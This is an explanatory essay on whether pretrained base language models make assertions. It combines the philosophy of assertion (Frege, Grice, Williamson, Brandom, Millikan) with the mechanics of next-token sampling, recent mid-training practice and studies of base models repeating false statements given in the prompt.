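# Whether pretrained base language models make any assertions

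## What is a base model, and what is it to assert something?

A base language model is a neural network trained only to predict what comes next in a text. ChatGPT, Claude and similar assistants begin as base models and are then trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. Few people use base models directly, but these models write fluently on almost any subject, and many of their sentences look like statements of fact.

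Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether anyone states anything when a base model produces such a sentence. People tend to take an answer for granted in everyday talk about language models. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, point out that researchers who worry about "hallucination", meaning falsehoods that a model presents as facts, already assume that some outputs present things as facts and others don't; people who accuse a model of lying assume even more.

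### How a base model writes

The network processes text as tokens, which are short chunks such as a common word with the space before it, a fragment of a rarer word, or a punctuation mark. Its vocabulary is a fixed list of tokens, usually tens of thousands to a few hundred thousand.

Take the prompt "The capital of Australia is". A small program cuts it into about five tokens and hands them to the network, which computes a score $z_i$ for every token $i$ in the vocabulary. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

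$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Whoever runs the model sets the "temperature", $T$. At $T = 1$, the probabilities are those that training produced. A lower $T$ shifts probability towards the tokens that were already most likely.

Suppose the result is 0.85 for "Canberra", 0.06 for "Sydney", and 0.09 spread thinly over everything else ("a", "the", "located" and so on). These figures are made up, but the shape is realistic. The network's part in this step is now over, and what it has delivered is a long list of probabilities, with no word picked out. A separate and very simple piece of software picks the word, by drawing one token at random with those odds. It adds the token to the end of the text and runs the network again on the longer text, which yields a new list, and so on until the draw lands on a special end-of-text token or the text reaches a length limit. The probability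 of a whole continuation $x_1, \dots, x_n$ is the product of the probabilities at each step:

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n \mid \text{prompt}) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(x_t \mid \text{prompt}, x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

With the figures above, about six runs in a hundred will produce "Sydney". In those runs, the model then takes "The capital of Australia is Sydney" as its input, as if a person had typed it, and is likely to continue with text that fits an author who believes it.

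During pretraining, developers feed the network existing documents and adjust it to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. They don't draw tokens from its predictions at this stage. People add the loop that turns predictions into new text afterwards.

A base model's prediction depends on all the preceding text, so its most likely continuation of "The capital of Australia is" can change from one document to another. In an encyclopedia entry, after a few sentences on Australia's population and currency, "Canberra" will be close to certain. In a comic short story, the same words might be spoken by a confused quiz contestant who has already called the penguin a fish. There, "Sydney" may well be the most likely continuation, because contestants in such scenes usually give wrong answers. The difference comes from the document, since the network's weights (the numbers that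 training adjusts) are the same in both cases, as is whatever information about Australia they hold.

### What "base" means in recent releases

Developers turn a base model into an assistant through post-training. *Position* (2025), a paper on the pitfalls of testing base models for reasoning, describes the usual stages. In instruction tuning, the model trains on pairs of user instructions and target responses, formatted in a "chat template" whose special tokens mark where the instruction starts and stops. In preference tuning, it trains on prompts that each come with one preferred and one rejected response. The paper uses "base" only for models that have been pretrained but not post-trained.

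An assistant asked "What is the capital of Australia?" will answer the question. A base model may answer it too, but it may just as well continue with "What is the capital of New Zealand?", because such questions often appear in lists.

Recent practice has blurred this textbook picture. Many developers now end pretraining with a shorter stage on selected material, which they call mid-training. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting which texts a model trained on, reproduces the mid-training mixture of OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The mixture includes 17 billion tokens of FLAN, a collection of language tasks that researchers rewrote as instructions with answers. Published recipes like this one do not match *Position*'s description of mid-training material as unlabelled and typically specialised by subject.

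According to the institute's report on the successor model, *Olmo 3* (2025), the model released as "Base" went through a mid-training stage of 100 billion tokens. About 6% of those tokens were instruction data, including 1.1 billion from the examples the institute had assembled to turn an earlier model into an assistant. Another 8% or so were "thinking traces", step-by-step reasoning that mostly came from other language models. Ordinary web pages and scientific PDFs made up only about a third. The developers say they wanted to prepare the model for post-training, but they found that the base model also improved. When they compared models trained on two otherwise similar mixes, the one trained with instructions and thinking traces did better on every group of base-model tests, averaging 50.7 rather than 48.8.

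*Olmo 3* describes an experiment in which the developers left the special chat tokens in the instruction data. The resulting base model started to emit those tokens itself, and its score on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 49.43 to 0, mainly because the scoring software could no longer find the answers. The developers then removed the tokens and separated the messages with blank lines. A base model can therefore have trained on instruction data without showing any outward trace of a chat format.

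Chatbot conversations influenced even the first stage, the selection of trillions of tokens of web text. The Olmo developers ranked web pages with an automatic quality filter, and the positive examples they used to train it included logs of people's conversations with chatbots. Pages that resembled a chatbot's answers were therefore more likely to be included.

Olmo is unusual mainly in how much its makers disclose. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) finds that a growing number of mainstream models include instruction data at this stage, and *OctoThinker* (2025), a study of how mid-training affects later reinforcement learning, calls the practice increasingly common. *Trinity Large*, Arcee AI's announcement of a 400-billion-parameter model, says that most "base" releases have some instruction data in them. Arcee therefore also released TrueBase, a checkpoint saved after 10 trillion of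 the run's 17 trillion tokens and trained on no instruction data. Even TrueBase was probably trained on some text written by other models. Over 8 trillion tokens of machine-generated text were prepared for the whole dataset, and the two later phases hold only 7 trillion tokens in total, so unless some of that text went unused, the first 10 trillion tokens must include part of it. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) chooses an older model, OpenAI's davinci-002, arguing that nobody can rule out that newer base models such as Llama or Mistral were trained on the output of other language models.

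Two definitions of "base model" that once picked out the same models no longer do. Olmo 3 Base fits the first, a model that has only ever learned to predict the next token, because mid-training changes the training text but not the method. It doesn't fit the second, which excludes any model trained on text written to show a model how an assistant behaves. The strict sense, which requires both conditions, now describes a few old models, occasional research checkpoints and an idealisation.

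This probably matters little for an argument about what next-token prediction as such involves, since that argument is about the idealisation. It matters more for experiments. Olmo 3's instruction data is roughly one token in a thousand of its total training, but it arrives near the end, and *Olmo 3* cites earlier findings that models memorise data from that stage most strongly. If a recent "base" checkpoint answers a question in a helpful, factual tone, it is hard to say whether it learned to do so from ordinary documents or from a few billion tokens of demonstrations. The category is still usable, but anyone reporting a result about a base model needs to name the checkpoint.

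### Force and content

In the late nineteenth century, the German logician Gottlob Frege distinguished a sentence's content, the thought it expresses, from its force, which is what a speaker does with that content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* gives the examples "Is the door shut?", "Shut the door!" and "The door is shut". All three share the proposition that the door is shut, but they differ in force. A speaker uses the first to ask whether the proposition is true, the second to get someone to make it true, and the third to assert it.

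Frege also separated grasping a thought from judging it to be true. As Kissine (2008) explains it in *Assertoric Commitments*, someone who merely grasps a thought realises that some state of affairs could make it true, without taking it to be true. In Frege's logical notation, a horizontal stroke marked what followed as a content that one could judge, and a vertical stroke in front of it showed that the writer judged it true.

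Sentences inside other sentences provide the clearest evidence that force and content are separate. Peter Pagin and Neri Marsili's *Assertion*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example "If it is raining, there will be umbrella salesmen in the street." Someone who asserts this utters "it is raining" with its ordinary meaning but leaves open whether it is raining.

A whole sentence can also be uttered without assertoric force. Suppose an actor playing the contestant in a stage version of the quiz story says, "The capital of Australia is Sydney." He has deliberately uttered a declarative sentence, but he hasn't told anyone anything about Australia. Frege also used the example of an actor, and noticed that extra words don't help. If the line is "It is true that the capital of Australia is Sydney", the phrase "it is true that" just becomes part of the content of the line.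 The American philosopher Donald Davidson later argued more generally that if a language had a special sign for "I am now asserting this", actors and jokers would use it too, so it wouldn't guarantee that anyone was asserting anything. Among people in ordinary circumstances, a declarative sentence said in a confident tone is good evidence of assertion, but it isn't proof.

A pupil who reads a true-or-false worksheet aloud to the class is in a similar position. She says "The capital of Australia is Sydney", and the others mark it true or false. Even if she knows the sentence is false, she has not lied. Williams and Bayne give a related example, in which someone says "N'djamena is the capital of Chad" to test a microphone or practise the pronunciation. That sentence is true, but the speaker is not asserting it.

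A person who quotes someone usually asserts that the words were said, not that they are true. "My brother said, 'The capital of Australia is Sydney'" is true if he said it, even though the capital is Canberra. The brother may not have asserted it either, since he could have been reading aloud from a worksheet.

The actor, the pupil and the person who quotes could all have asserted the sentence but were doing something else with it. A sentence can also lack force in a more radical way, because whatever produced it wasn't saying anything at all. Williams and Bayne imagine ants that happen to trace "N'djamena is the capital of Chad" in the sand. The ants produce a sentence without pretending, rehearsing or quoting.

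### Four accounts of what asserting is

If words alone don't make an assertion, something else must, and there is no agreement on what. Harris, Fogal and Moss, in *Speech Acts*, distinguish five families of theory about speech acts in general. One of them appeals to convention. In its simplest form, which still has defenders, uttering a declarative sentence is enough to make an assertion, but an actor on stage utters declarative sentences without asserting them. The debate over language models relies mostly on four ideas. They are easiest to compare in an ordinary case, such as a human encyclopedist who writes "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and means it.

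On the first account, her state of mind makes this an assertion. In the simplest version, the sentence expresses her belief. In the version that descends from the British philosopher Paul Grice, she intends her readers to believe that Canberra is the capital, to recognise that she intends this, and to believe it partly for that reason.

Other philosophers define assertion by a rule. Timothy Williamson proposed a single rule, that you must assert something only if you know it. Others replace knowledge with truth, justification or belief. On these accounts, the encyclopedist's sentence is an assertion because the rule applies to it. The rule would still apply if she broke it, so a lie is also an assertion.

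A third group points to the commitments she takes on by writing the sentence. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce held that she makes herself liable to penalties if it turns out false. Robert Brandom holds that she must defend it if challenged, and that she entitles others to repeat it and build on it. Kissine notes that writers in this area discuss two different commitments, one to the truth of what the speaker says and one to having good grounds for it.

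The last account appeals to function, in roughly the sense that a heart's function is to pump blood. Ruth Millikan argues that the function of the indicative mood, the grammatical form of plain statements, is to make hearers believe what the sentence expresses. It has that function because indicative sentences have produced such beliefs in the past, and that success explains why speakers keep using them. A sentence can therefore have this function because of its form and that form's history, even if the speaker doesn't intend it on that occasion.

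On all four accounts, the encyclopedist makes an assertion, because she has the belief, falls under the rule, would owe her readers a correction, and uses a form of words with the right history. These features mostly occur together in human conversation, so a theorist can pick one as the essence of assertion and treat the rest as typical of it. Text from a language model is harder to classify because it may have some of the features without the others.

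### Three candidates for the speaker

The sentence "The model said that the capital of Australia is Sydney" could attribute the statement to at least three different things.

The network is the fixed set of weights that turns a text into probabilities. It is the same whether the document is an encyclopedia entry or a comic story, and it is what developers train, copy and release.

The simulated author is the writer or character whose text the continuation resembles. In the encyclopedia entry, this is an anonymous reference writer. The story has two, the narrator and the contestant who speaks the line. Within the fiction, the contestant asserts that Sydney is the capital, while the narrator only reports that he did. Simulated authors change with the text, even though the network stays the same. A new prompt brings a new one, a change of scene can end one, and a dialogue can contain several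 who contradict each other. They have beliefs and intentions in the way Sherlock Holmes does, and whether anything real corresponds to those beliefs is part of the dispute.

Finally, the people who use the text may assert it, whether they wrote the prompt, put the output on a company website, or passed it on after reading it. A student who pastes "The capital of Australia is Canberra" into a geography essay and hands it in as her own answer has asserted it on all four accounts, even if nobody had asserted it when it was only text on her screen.

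## Why might continuing a document commit a model to nothing?

A base model can end an encyclopedia entry with "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and, given the comic story about the quiz contestant, write "The capital of Australia is Sydney". If a human encyclopedist put both sentences into her articles, readers could ask her which one she meant. Some writers on language models think there is nothing to ask here, because all the model did was continue two documents. Their argument runs roughly like this:

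1. Training rewards a base model for giving high probability to the text that comes next, whether or not that text is true.
2. So the same weights produce a sentence in one context and contradict it in another, with equal readiness.
3. Nothing in the model stands behind either sentence. It has no view of its own that one of them expresses and the other misstates.
4. Asserting something means standing behind it.
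5. So the model asserts neither sentence.

The claim about training is the easiest to check, because it follows from the way developers score the network. For each token in a training document, the error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to that token. Suppose that in some kind of document a fraction $q$ of writers finish the sentence with "Canberra" and everyone else writes "Sydney". A network that gives "Canberra" the probability $p$ then has an average error of

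$$L(p) = -q\log p - (1-q)\log(1-p)$$

The derivative, $-q/p + (1-q)/(1-p)$, is zero exactly when $p = q$, so the network's error is lowest when the probability it gives each word matches how often people write that word. Which city is Australia's capital affects the error only by affecting what people write. If 60% of a set of school quizzes say "Sydney" and the rest say "Canberra", a network that gives "Canberra" a probability above 0.4 on those quizzes has a higher error than one that gives it exactly 0.4.

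### Simulators and simulated authors

The idea behind this argument comes largely from "Simulators", an essay the pseudonymous researcher janus published in September 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out. Researchers at the time mostly tested base models such as OpenAI's GPT-3 on questions with one right answer, which janus thought gave a misleading idea of what the models do. The likely continuation of a question may be a confident mistake or no answer. Training pushes the model to imitate human writing realistically, errors included, rather than to be correct. The essay quotes a user who told the model to simulate a "supersmart" version of itself and immediately got the right answer. On this view, the instruction worked by changing which kind of text was likely to follow, not by making the model try harder.

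In the essay, janus compares the network to the laws of physics. Those laws govern both the student who passes an exam and the student who fails, but nobody concludes from the failure that the laws haven't mastered the material. Likewise, janus attributes aims and mistakes to the simulated authors rather than the network. The essay also proposes a "prediction orthogonality thesis": a model trained to predict can simulate agents with any aims, pursuing them with any degree of skill up to the limit of the model's own power. For example, a network that predicts chess games well has to predict both a beginner's blunders and a grandmaster's attacks. If the thesis is right, a network can simulate an honest reference writer or a swindler without sharing the aims of either. In fact, janus resists even calling the network a role-player, because that suggests a performer behind the roles, and janus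 had seen no evidence of one.

The comparison with physics fails when it comes to stored information. The laws of physics contain no information about Australia, so whatever the student knows about it has to be in the student. A network's weights do hold such information, and the same stored fact can be used in an encyclopedia entry, a travel blog or a character's dialogue in a novel. The essay concedes that its conclusion about knowledge in the exam case doesn't directly apply to the network. A network without aims might still have something like knowledge.

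Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, tested a similar picture on a small scale. Andreas generated 10,000 articles from an imaginary encyclopedia and trained a small network to predict them. Each article lists ten propositions by one writer, with no byline. A third of the writers believe one set of propositions, A, another third believe a different set, B, and the rest believe everything in both sets, even where they conflict.

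The trained network's articles contradicted each other, as the originals did, but each one read like the work of a single author. The generated articles were close to the even split in the training data: 31% fitted an A-author, 33% fitted a B-author, and 36% fitted only an author who believed everything. A simple classifier could identify the author's type with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state halfway through an article, although the training data didn't label authors. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for A-articles, the network wrote A-propositions 89% of the time.

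Andreas concludes that language models sometimes form partial representations of an author's beliefs and goals, and that these shape the text much as a person's beliefs and goals shape what she writes. Andreas therefore considers the models promising components for systems that do communicate intentionally, but argues that the network as a whole has no communicative intentions, because its articles give differing accounts of the toy world they describe. Andreas adds in a footnote that if people with incompatible beliefs wrote the training text, there is no reason to expect the whole model to encode a belief about any proposition, and that only the authors it models in context have beliefs.

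The toy experiment can't support a claim that broad. Nothing in its data favours set A or set B, so tracking which one is true couldn't improve the network's predictions. Real writers disagree about a great deal, but they mostly get capital cities right, and those who don't make different mistakes. A network that separates the accurate answer from the popular mistakes will be better at predicting well-informed authors. Tracking the truth may therefore improve its predictions, even though training never rewards truth as such.

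### A worked example with two authors

The idea that a network infers an author and writes accordingly has a simple mathematical form:

$$P(\text{text}\mid\text{context}) = \sum_{\text{authors}} P(\text{author}\mid\text{context}) \times P(\text{text}\mid\text{author},\text{context})$$

Each person who might have written the context has some probability of continuing with this text. The probability of the continuation is the average of these probabilities, with more weight given to the more probable authors.

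Suppose there are only two candidates for a piece of writing about world capitals. One is careful and finishes "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra" 99% of the time. The other is often mistaken and writes "Canberra" only 20% of the time. The context so far makes the careful author much more likely, at 0.9 to 0.1. The probability of "Canberra" is then

$$0.9 \times 0.99 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.911$$

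Now add one sentence to the context: "The capital of Canada is Toronto." (It is Ottawa.) Say the careful author would write this with probability 0.01 and the mistaken one with probability 0.36. To update the weights, multiply each by the matching probability, which gives 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 and 0.1 × 0.36 = 0.036, and divide by their sum, 0.045. The careful author's weight drops to 0.2 and the mistaken author's rises to 0.8. The probability of "Canberra" becomes

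$$0.2 \times 0.99 + 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.358$$

The model still gives the careful author a 99% chance of getting Australia right, so it has lost no knowledge. A sentence about Canada has only changed which author the model is probably continuing.

The next random draw changes the weights again. If the software draws "Canberra", the weight on the careful author rises back to about 0.55. If it draws another city, that weight falls to 0.003, and the rest of the document will almost certainly read like the work of someone who is bad at geography. A random draw from the network's probabilities therefore determines what kind of author the document has. A person who sincerely writes that the capital is Sydney believed it before she wrote it, but here the document gets an author who believes the error only after the error has been drawn.

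Andreas describes the same process in general terms. The model starts with no commitment to any set of beliefs, and each token adds information about the speaker, partly at random. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) gives the example of a chatbot playing twenty questions. A human player thinks of an object at the start and sticks to it, but the chatbot generates one only when it has to reveal the answer. That object fits its earlier replies, and rerunning the last step can produce a different one that fits just as well. The paper suggests that characters work the same way, with a range of possible roles staying open throughout.

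None of this shows that a real network reasons about authors. The formula is a law of probability, and it holds however we divide up the possible sources of a text. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* adds that describing a model as playing many roles at once doesn't imply that the network represents them explicitly. Andreas's classifier is evidence that a tiny network represents authors, but Andreas thinks that large models infer authors less cleanly, because they sometimes contradict themselves within a single document.

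### What base models do with a false statement

If something like the formula is right, a false statement in the prompt should change what a base model writes next, even when the model has the correct answer stored. Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, tested this on nine base models and the instruction-tuned version of each. The models had between 1 and 30 billion parameters and came from the open Llama (Meta), Qwen (Alibaba) and Gemma (Google) families.

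The researchers took facts from a question-answering dataset, swapped in a wrong answer and phrased each falsehood in up to 19 ways, from a plain statement to sarcasm, which gave 65,702 false statements. After each one, they asked a model two yes-or-no questions in separate prompts. After "The capital of France is London", for instance, they asked whether London is the capital and whether Paris is. A model followed its context if it answered yes for London and no for Paris, and kept to its stored answer if it did the reverse. The context-following rate is the share of these two outcomes in which the model followed its context. The researchers excluded every fact that a model got wrong without the false statement, so a lack of stored knowledge can't explain the results.

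Most of the base models followed the false statements more than their tuned versions did, and in the Llama and Gemma families larger models followed them less than smaller ones. The clearest exception was Qwen3-8B, whose tuned version followed its context 10.6% more than the base version. A revised version of *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* drops two models that knew too few of the facts and draws the milder conclusion that base models are at least as susceptible as tuned ones. The Qwen3-8B difference grows to 18.1% in that version. The revised paper suggests that instruction tuning trains models to attend more closely to instructions in the prompt, but that would lead one to expect tuned models to be more susceptible.

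*Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger gap with a more direct test. A typical prompt states that Russia's capital is Tokyo, then repeats the sentence but stops just before the city's name, and the model has to continue. Base and tuned models received the same text, without chat formatting. In a second condition, the researchers expanded the falsehood into a short passage with invented evidence, such as a government website that lists Tokyo as the capital. The table gives the share of prompts that each model completed with the false answer.

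| Model | One false sentence: base | One false sentence: tuned | False passage: base | False passage: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 67.5% | 26.3% | 98.3% | 95.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 64.5% | 22.0% | 100% | 87.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87.0% | 36.9% | 99.7% | 99.2% |

These models are small, and the one-sentence prompt encourages repetition, since a document that starts the same sentence twice will usually finish it the same way. The researchers also chose facts whose answers were a single token, and didn't check that each model could already supply those answers. In some cases, a model may therefore have repeated the prompt's answer because it lacked the fact, such as where Wesco International is headquartered.

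Pandere and colleagues also looked at attention heads inside the models, the components that carry information from one position in the text to another. Some heads push towards the answer in the prompt and others towards the stored one. When they disabled the five heads that pushed hardest towards the prompt, the base models' rate of following it fell by 31 percentage points in Llama, 41 in Qwen and 83 in Gemma. Disabling random heads from the same layers had almost no effect. Some of the fall could come from answers that matched neither option, but it suggests that the stored fact was often still available and had been outweighed. In the worked example, too, the model keeps the stored fact about Canberra while the probability of writing it collapses.

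A model's answer can also depend on who in the document delivers the falsehood. Han, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Instruction-Tuning on LLM's Susceptibility to Misinformation*, gave models multiple-choice questions that they could answer unaided, together with a misleading paragraph. All four base models were most likely to adopt the wrong answer when the paragraph appeared in the assistant's turn. After instruction tuning, three of the four were most susceptible to a paragraph from the user. Han and colleagues think that pretraining teaches models to pay more attention to the assistant. The author formula suggests another explanation. An assistant that has just presented a false paragraph is probably misinformed and will answer accordingly, whereas a false paragraph from the user is weaker evidence about what the assistant believes.

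These results fit the no-commitment argument but don't establish it. They also show that "equal readiness" is an exaggeration, since base models often keep to the stored answer, and larger ones do so more often. A defender of the argument can reply that the models are still only predicting text, because most people who write about capitals get them right. Separating the two readings would require comparing how often models repeat a falsehood with how often human documents do in the same position, which these experiments don't do.

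Philosophers of assertion distinguish going along with a supposition from accepting it as true, and the measurements also don't separate the two. In the revised analysis by Du and colleagues, which pooled base and tuned models, "Suppose London is the capital of France" was among the phrasings that models followed more than average. A person who answers "yes" under that supposition hasn't changed her mind about France. A model's "yes" could mean that it is going along with the supposition, that it has accepted it, or neither. And since tuned models repeated the false passages in 88% to 99% of cases, anyone who takes context-following as proof that base models commit to nothing has to say the same about assistants.

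### Imitated mistakes

A base model can also produce a falsehood when the prompt contains none. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, using 817 questions that some people get wrong because of them. It uses the term "imitative falsehoods" for false answers that are likely given the training text. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version of GPT-3 replied, "You smash a mirror," while the largest said that you will have seven years of bad luck.

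The best model, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a human participant. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones in the same family. We would expect this if training rewards likely text, since a model that imitates human writing better also imitates superstitions better. The low score does not measure GPT-3's general accuracy, because the researchers designed the test against that model. They discarded questions that it consistently answered correctly, kept 437, and used what they had learned to write 380 more.

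They also gave the largest GPT-3 different prompts, some encouraging truthfulness and some discouraging it. The prompts significantly changed how many answers were truthful, but hardly changed how many were both truthful and informative. So the extra truthful answers must mostly have been uninformative, such as "No comment". These count as truthful because the benchmark's definition only requires that an answer avoid "asserting a false statement", which, taken literally, means that a model that asserts nothing would score 100% for truthfulness.

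TruthfulQA is now mainly of historical interest. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could score 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* announced a two-option version in response, and reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest assistant at the time, was probably close to human level. *HalluLens* (2025), a later benchmark of false model output, notes that some of TruthfulQA's reference answers are wrong or out of date.

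The finding that larger base models are less truthful hasn't held up as a general rule. Amin (2026), in *Lying Is Just a Phase*, compared public benchmark scores for 63 base models from 16 families. Among the smaller models of most families, TruthfulQA scores fell as scores on a commonsense test rose, but above a certain size both rose. The turning point varied from about 0.12 billion parameters in one family to 7 billion in another. Families trained on carefully selected or machine-written text, such as Microsoft's Phi, showed no fall at any size. The analysis has a single author, covers only a handful of models in each family, and relies on a benchmark with known flaws. It also fits poorly with the original result, in which the decline extended to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

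Even if the reversal is real, training may still reward only likely text. A model trained on textbooks will repeat fewer superstitions than one trained on forums, because textbooks contain fewer of them. A larger model may also be better at predicting from a question's style that a well-informed person will answer it.

### Does contradiction show that nobody is speaking?

Contradicting oneself across contexts is compatible with making assertions. A barrister may argue in one case that a type of contract is valid and in the next, for a different client, that it isn't. A novelist writes dialogue for characters who disagree. Both can still make assertions of their own. People also contradict themselves when speaking for themselves. A politician who tells one audience that crime is rising and another that it is falling has asserted both, perhaps without believing either. The argument that a model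 commits itself to nothing therefore has to rest on the premise that there is no speaker behind its sentences, rather than on contradictions between them.

Its defenders can point out that one can take the barrister aside and ask what she really thinks, whereas any question put to a base model is just more text for it to continue. If the prompt is "Now speak as yourself, the language model: what is the capital of Australia?", the model will continue with whatever usually follows a line like that, which may well come from science fiction. There is no more reason to treat the answer as the network's own view than to treat the contestant's line in the comic story that way.

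The politician may not have a sincere opinion either, but he is one person. He can remember the first speech while he gives the second, and both audiences can hold him to account. Nothing comparable in a base model carries a statement over from one document to the next. That is a good reason to deny that the network is a single speaker who asserts all of its text, but there could still be many speakers, each confined to one document. A simulated author can be perfectly consistent throughout its document.

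Whether a simulated author can do something real depends on the activity. An actor playing a surgeon doesn't save anyone, but if she plays a quiz champion and correctly answers questions she has never seen, she really has got them right. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) makes a similar point about a base model that has been suitably fine-tuned and prompted to play a helpful assistant. The model answers factual questions as if it believed its answers, and in that narrow setting there is little to distinguish role play from the real thing. The objection that the speaker is only a character is therefore weaker against a factual answer than against a declaration of love, though a correct answer still needn't be an assertion, as the pupil reading a worksheet aloud shows.

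### Does the training objective settle what the network does?

The argument also relies on an inference from what training rewards to what the trained network does, and that inference needs support. Natural selection favored leaving descendants, not speaking the truth, yet humans make assertions. Children learn many of their first words by copying adults. If being shaped only by imitation ruled out asserting anything, it would be hard to explain how children begin to make assertions.

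An objective determines which outputs count as good on the training data, but not which internal process produces them or what that process will do with a prompt unlike anything in the data. janus's essay allows for this by calling GPT a simulator only insofar as the network has learned to do what training rewarded. In recent base models, mid-training on instruction data leaves the objective unchanged but can make a helpful, mostly accurate answerer the most likely author of a reply. So two networks with the same objective can differ a lot in what they write by default.

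A base model's training history gives no particular reason to expect that its sentences have the function of describing the world correctly. On some theories of assertion, having that function is decisive. On other theories, the network's current behavior matters, regardless of how it was trained.

A base model may draw a wrong answer by chance and then continue as if it were right. In the example of the two authors, before Toronto is mentioned, the careful author has a weight of 0.9 and the software draws a city other than Canberra about nine times in a hundred. Someone who stood behind "Canberra" would notice the slip and take it back. Instead, the careful author's weight falls to 0.1, and the document continues in the voice of someone who believes the mistake. A real base model might do better, because some human documents, such as forum posts and transcripts of speech, contain corrections.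 Published reference works rarely do, since their authors fix mistakes before publication. A good predictor of encyclopedias would therefore tend to leave the wrong capital uncorrected, even with the right one stored in its parameters.

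## Do base models meet the conditions that theories of assertion set?

The argument that base models commit themselves to nothing depends on the premise that asserting something means committing oneself to it. Philosophers disagree about what that commitment involves, so a base model could meet the conditions of one account but not another. Most of them developed their accounts for people, and most of those who have since applied the accounts to machines were considering chatbots. Some of their conclusions change for a base model that has just ended an encyclopedia entry with "The capital of Australia is Canberra".

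### Intending someone to believe you

Grice defined what it is to mean something by an utterance, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adapts his definition to assertion. The speaker must intend a hearer to believe what she says, to recognise that intention, and to believe her at least partly because he recognises it. The last condition separates telling people something from merely getting them to believe it. If you leave an atlas open on a friend's desk, he may learn that Canberra is the capital without knowing or caring who left it there. If you tell him, you expect him to believe it partly because he sees that you want him to.

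All three intentions need a hearer, and a base model has no information about who will read its text beyond what the text suggests. The network performs the same calculation whether the person who typed the prompt reads the output or a script scores and deletes it. The simulated reference writer does have readers, but they are fictional.

The way the word is chosen is also a problem for attributing an intention to the model. An intention to tell readers about Canberra would have to exist before the sentence does, but at that point there is only a list of probabilities, and a random draw determines whether the sentence names Canberra or Sydney. After drawing "Sydney", the network will often continue with text that fits it, which makes it hard to treat "Canberra" as the intended word and "Sydney" as a slip.

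Williams and Bayne don't rule out that language models have something like intentions. They cite experiments on "function vectors", internal states that represent a task such as naming a country's capital or translating into Spanish. Researchers could start or interrupt the task by intervening on these states. Pretraining could well produce such states, since a network needs to track what kind of list it is in order to continue a list of countries and capitals. But a state that makes a network continue a list isn't an intention about anyone's beliefs.

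People can make assertions without passing Grice's test, so a base model's failure to pass it is weaker evidence that the model makes none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Assertion* points to some autistic speakers who clearly make assertions by everyday standards but fail false-belief tests, which check whether someone can distinguish what a person believes from what is true. If these speakers don't understand what believing is, they can't intend to make anyone believe anything. A suspect who has given up hope of convincing the police but keeps repeating "I was at home" is also asserting it. We could weaken the condition so that a speaker only has to mean to say something to somebody. The autistic speakers and the suspect would then meet it, but a base model generating an encyclopedia entry would not, because it isn't addressing anyone.

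### Being able to believe what you say

Liars assert things they don't believe, so assertion can't require belief in what is said, although some early accounts held that it does. The more plausible condition is that a speaker must be *able* to believe or disbelieve what she says. The philosopher Bernard Williams, whom Williams and Bayne quote, tied assertion to "deciding to say something which does or does not mirror what you believe". On his view, a speaker must have beliefs and decide whether to voice them.

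Suppose a base model does have belief-like states. Researchers have found internal states that track whether a statement is true, though they dispute what these states amount to. When the model writes "Sydney" in the comic story, it has stored information that the answer is Canberra. A person in that position would be lying, joking or writing fiction, depending on what she had decided to do. In the base model, the stored information is one influence on the prediction, alongside the genre and the contestant's earlier blunders, and nothing is obviously a decision to voice the belief or hold it back.

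*Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Hase and colleagues, 2024) proposes measuring the strength of a language model's beliefs by its next-token probabilities alone. This is a natural idea for a system that answers questions in its own voice, but it gives odd results for a base model. In the earlier example with two possible authors, a false sentence about Canada made "Canberra" much less probable. If such probabilities were degrees of belief, the model would have come to doubt that Canberra is Australia's capital because the text got Canada's capital wrong. The measure would also make insincerity nearly impossible, because whatever the model was most likely to write, including "Sydney" in the comic story, would count as what it most strongly believed.

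The philosopher Peter Pagin has a more forgiving account, on which an assertion is an utterance that is "prima facie informative". Its surface features, such as the declarative form, normally go with a speaker who says the sentence partly because she believes it and a hearer who becomes more confident of it. These are defaults, so an individual speaker can lie and an individual hearer can be suspicious. A base model's sentence has the right surface features, and many readers will respond in the normal way. In a sense, the model even writes "Canberra" as Australia's capital because it is true, since the truth is what led most people to write it. But in Pagin's pattern the speaker holds the belief, and here it was held by the people who wrote the training text. Pagin designed his account for human conversation, and it doesn't obviously settle whether a default that people established also covers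 text from a machine.

### Rules, and what puts them in force

According to rule accounts, you may assert something only if it meets a standard. Williamson's standard is knowledge, and his rivals propose truth, justification or belief. "The capital of Australia is Canberra" satisfies the truth rule, whoever or whatever produced it. But so does the sentence about N'djamena that someone says to test a microphone, which isn't an assertion, so satisfying the rule isn't enough to make a sentence an assertion. On these accounts, to assert something is to say it and thereby come under the rule, so whether a base model makes assertions depends on when the rule applies.

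Accounts that define assertion by the obligation a speaker incurs are weakest at explaining what she does to incur it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Which Kind of Norm?* reports that the philosophers John MacFarlane and Ishani Maitra doubt that such a definition explains what an assertion is. We need that explanation to judge whether a base model makes assertions, though we can manage without it for people, because we usually recognise their assertions before we ask whether they obey any rule.

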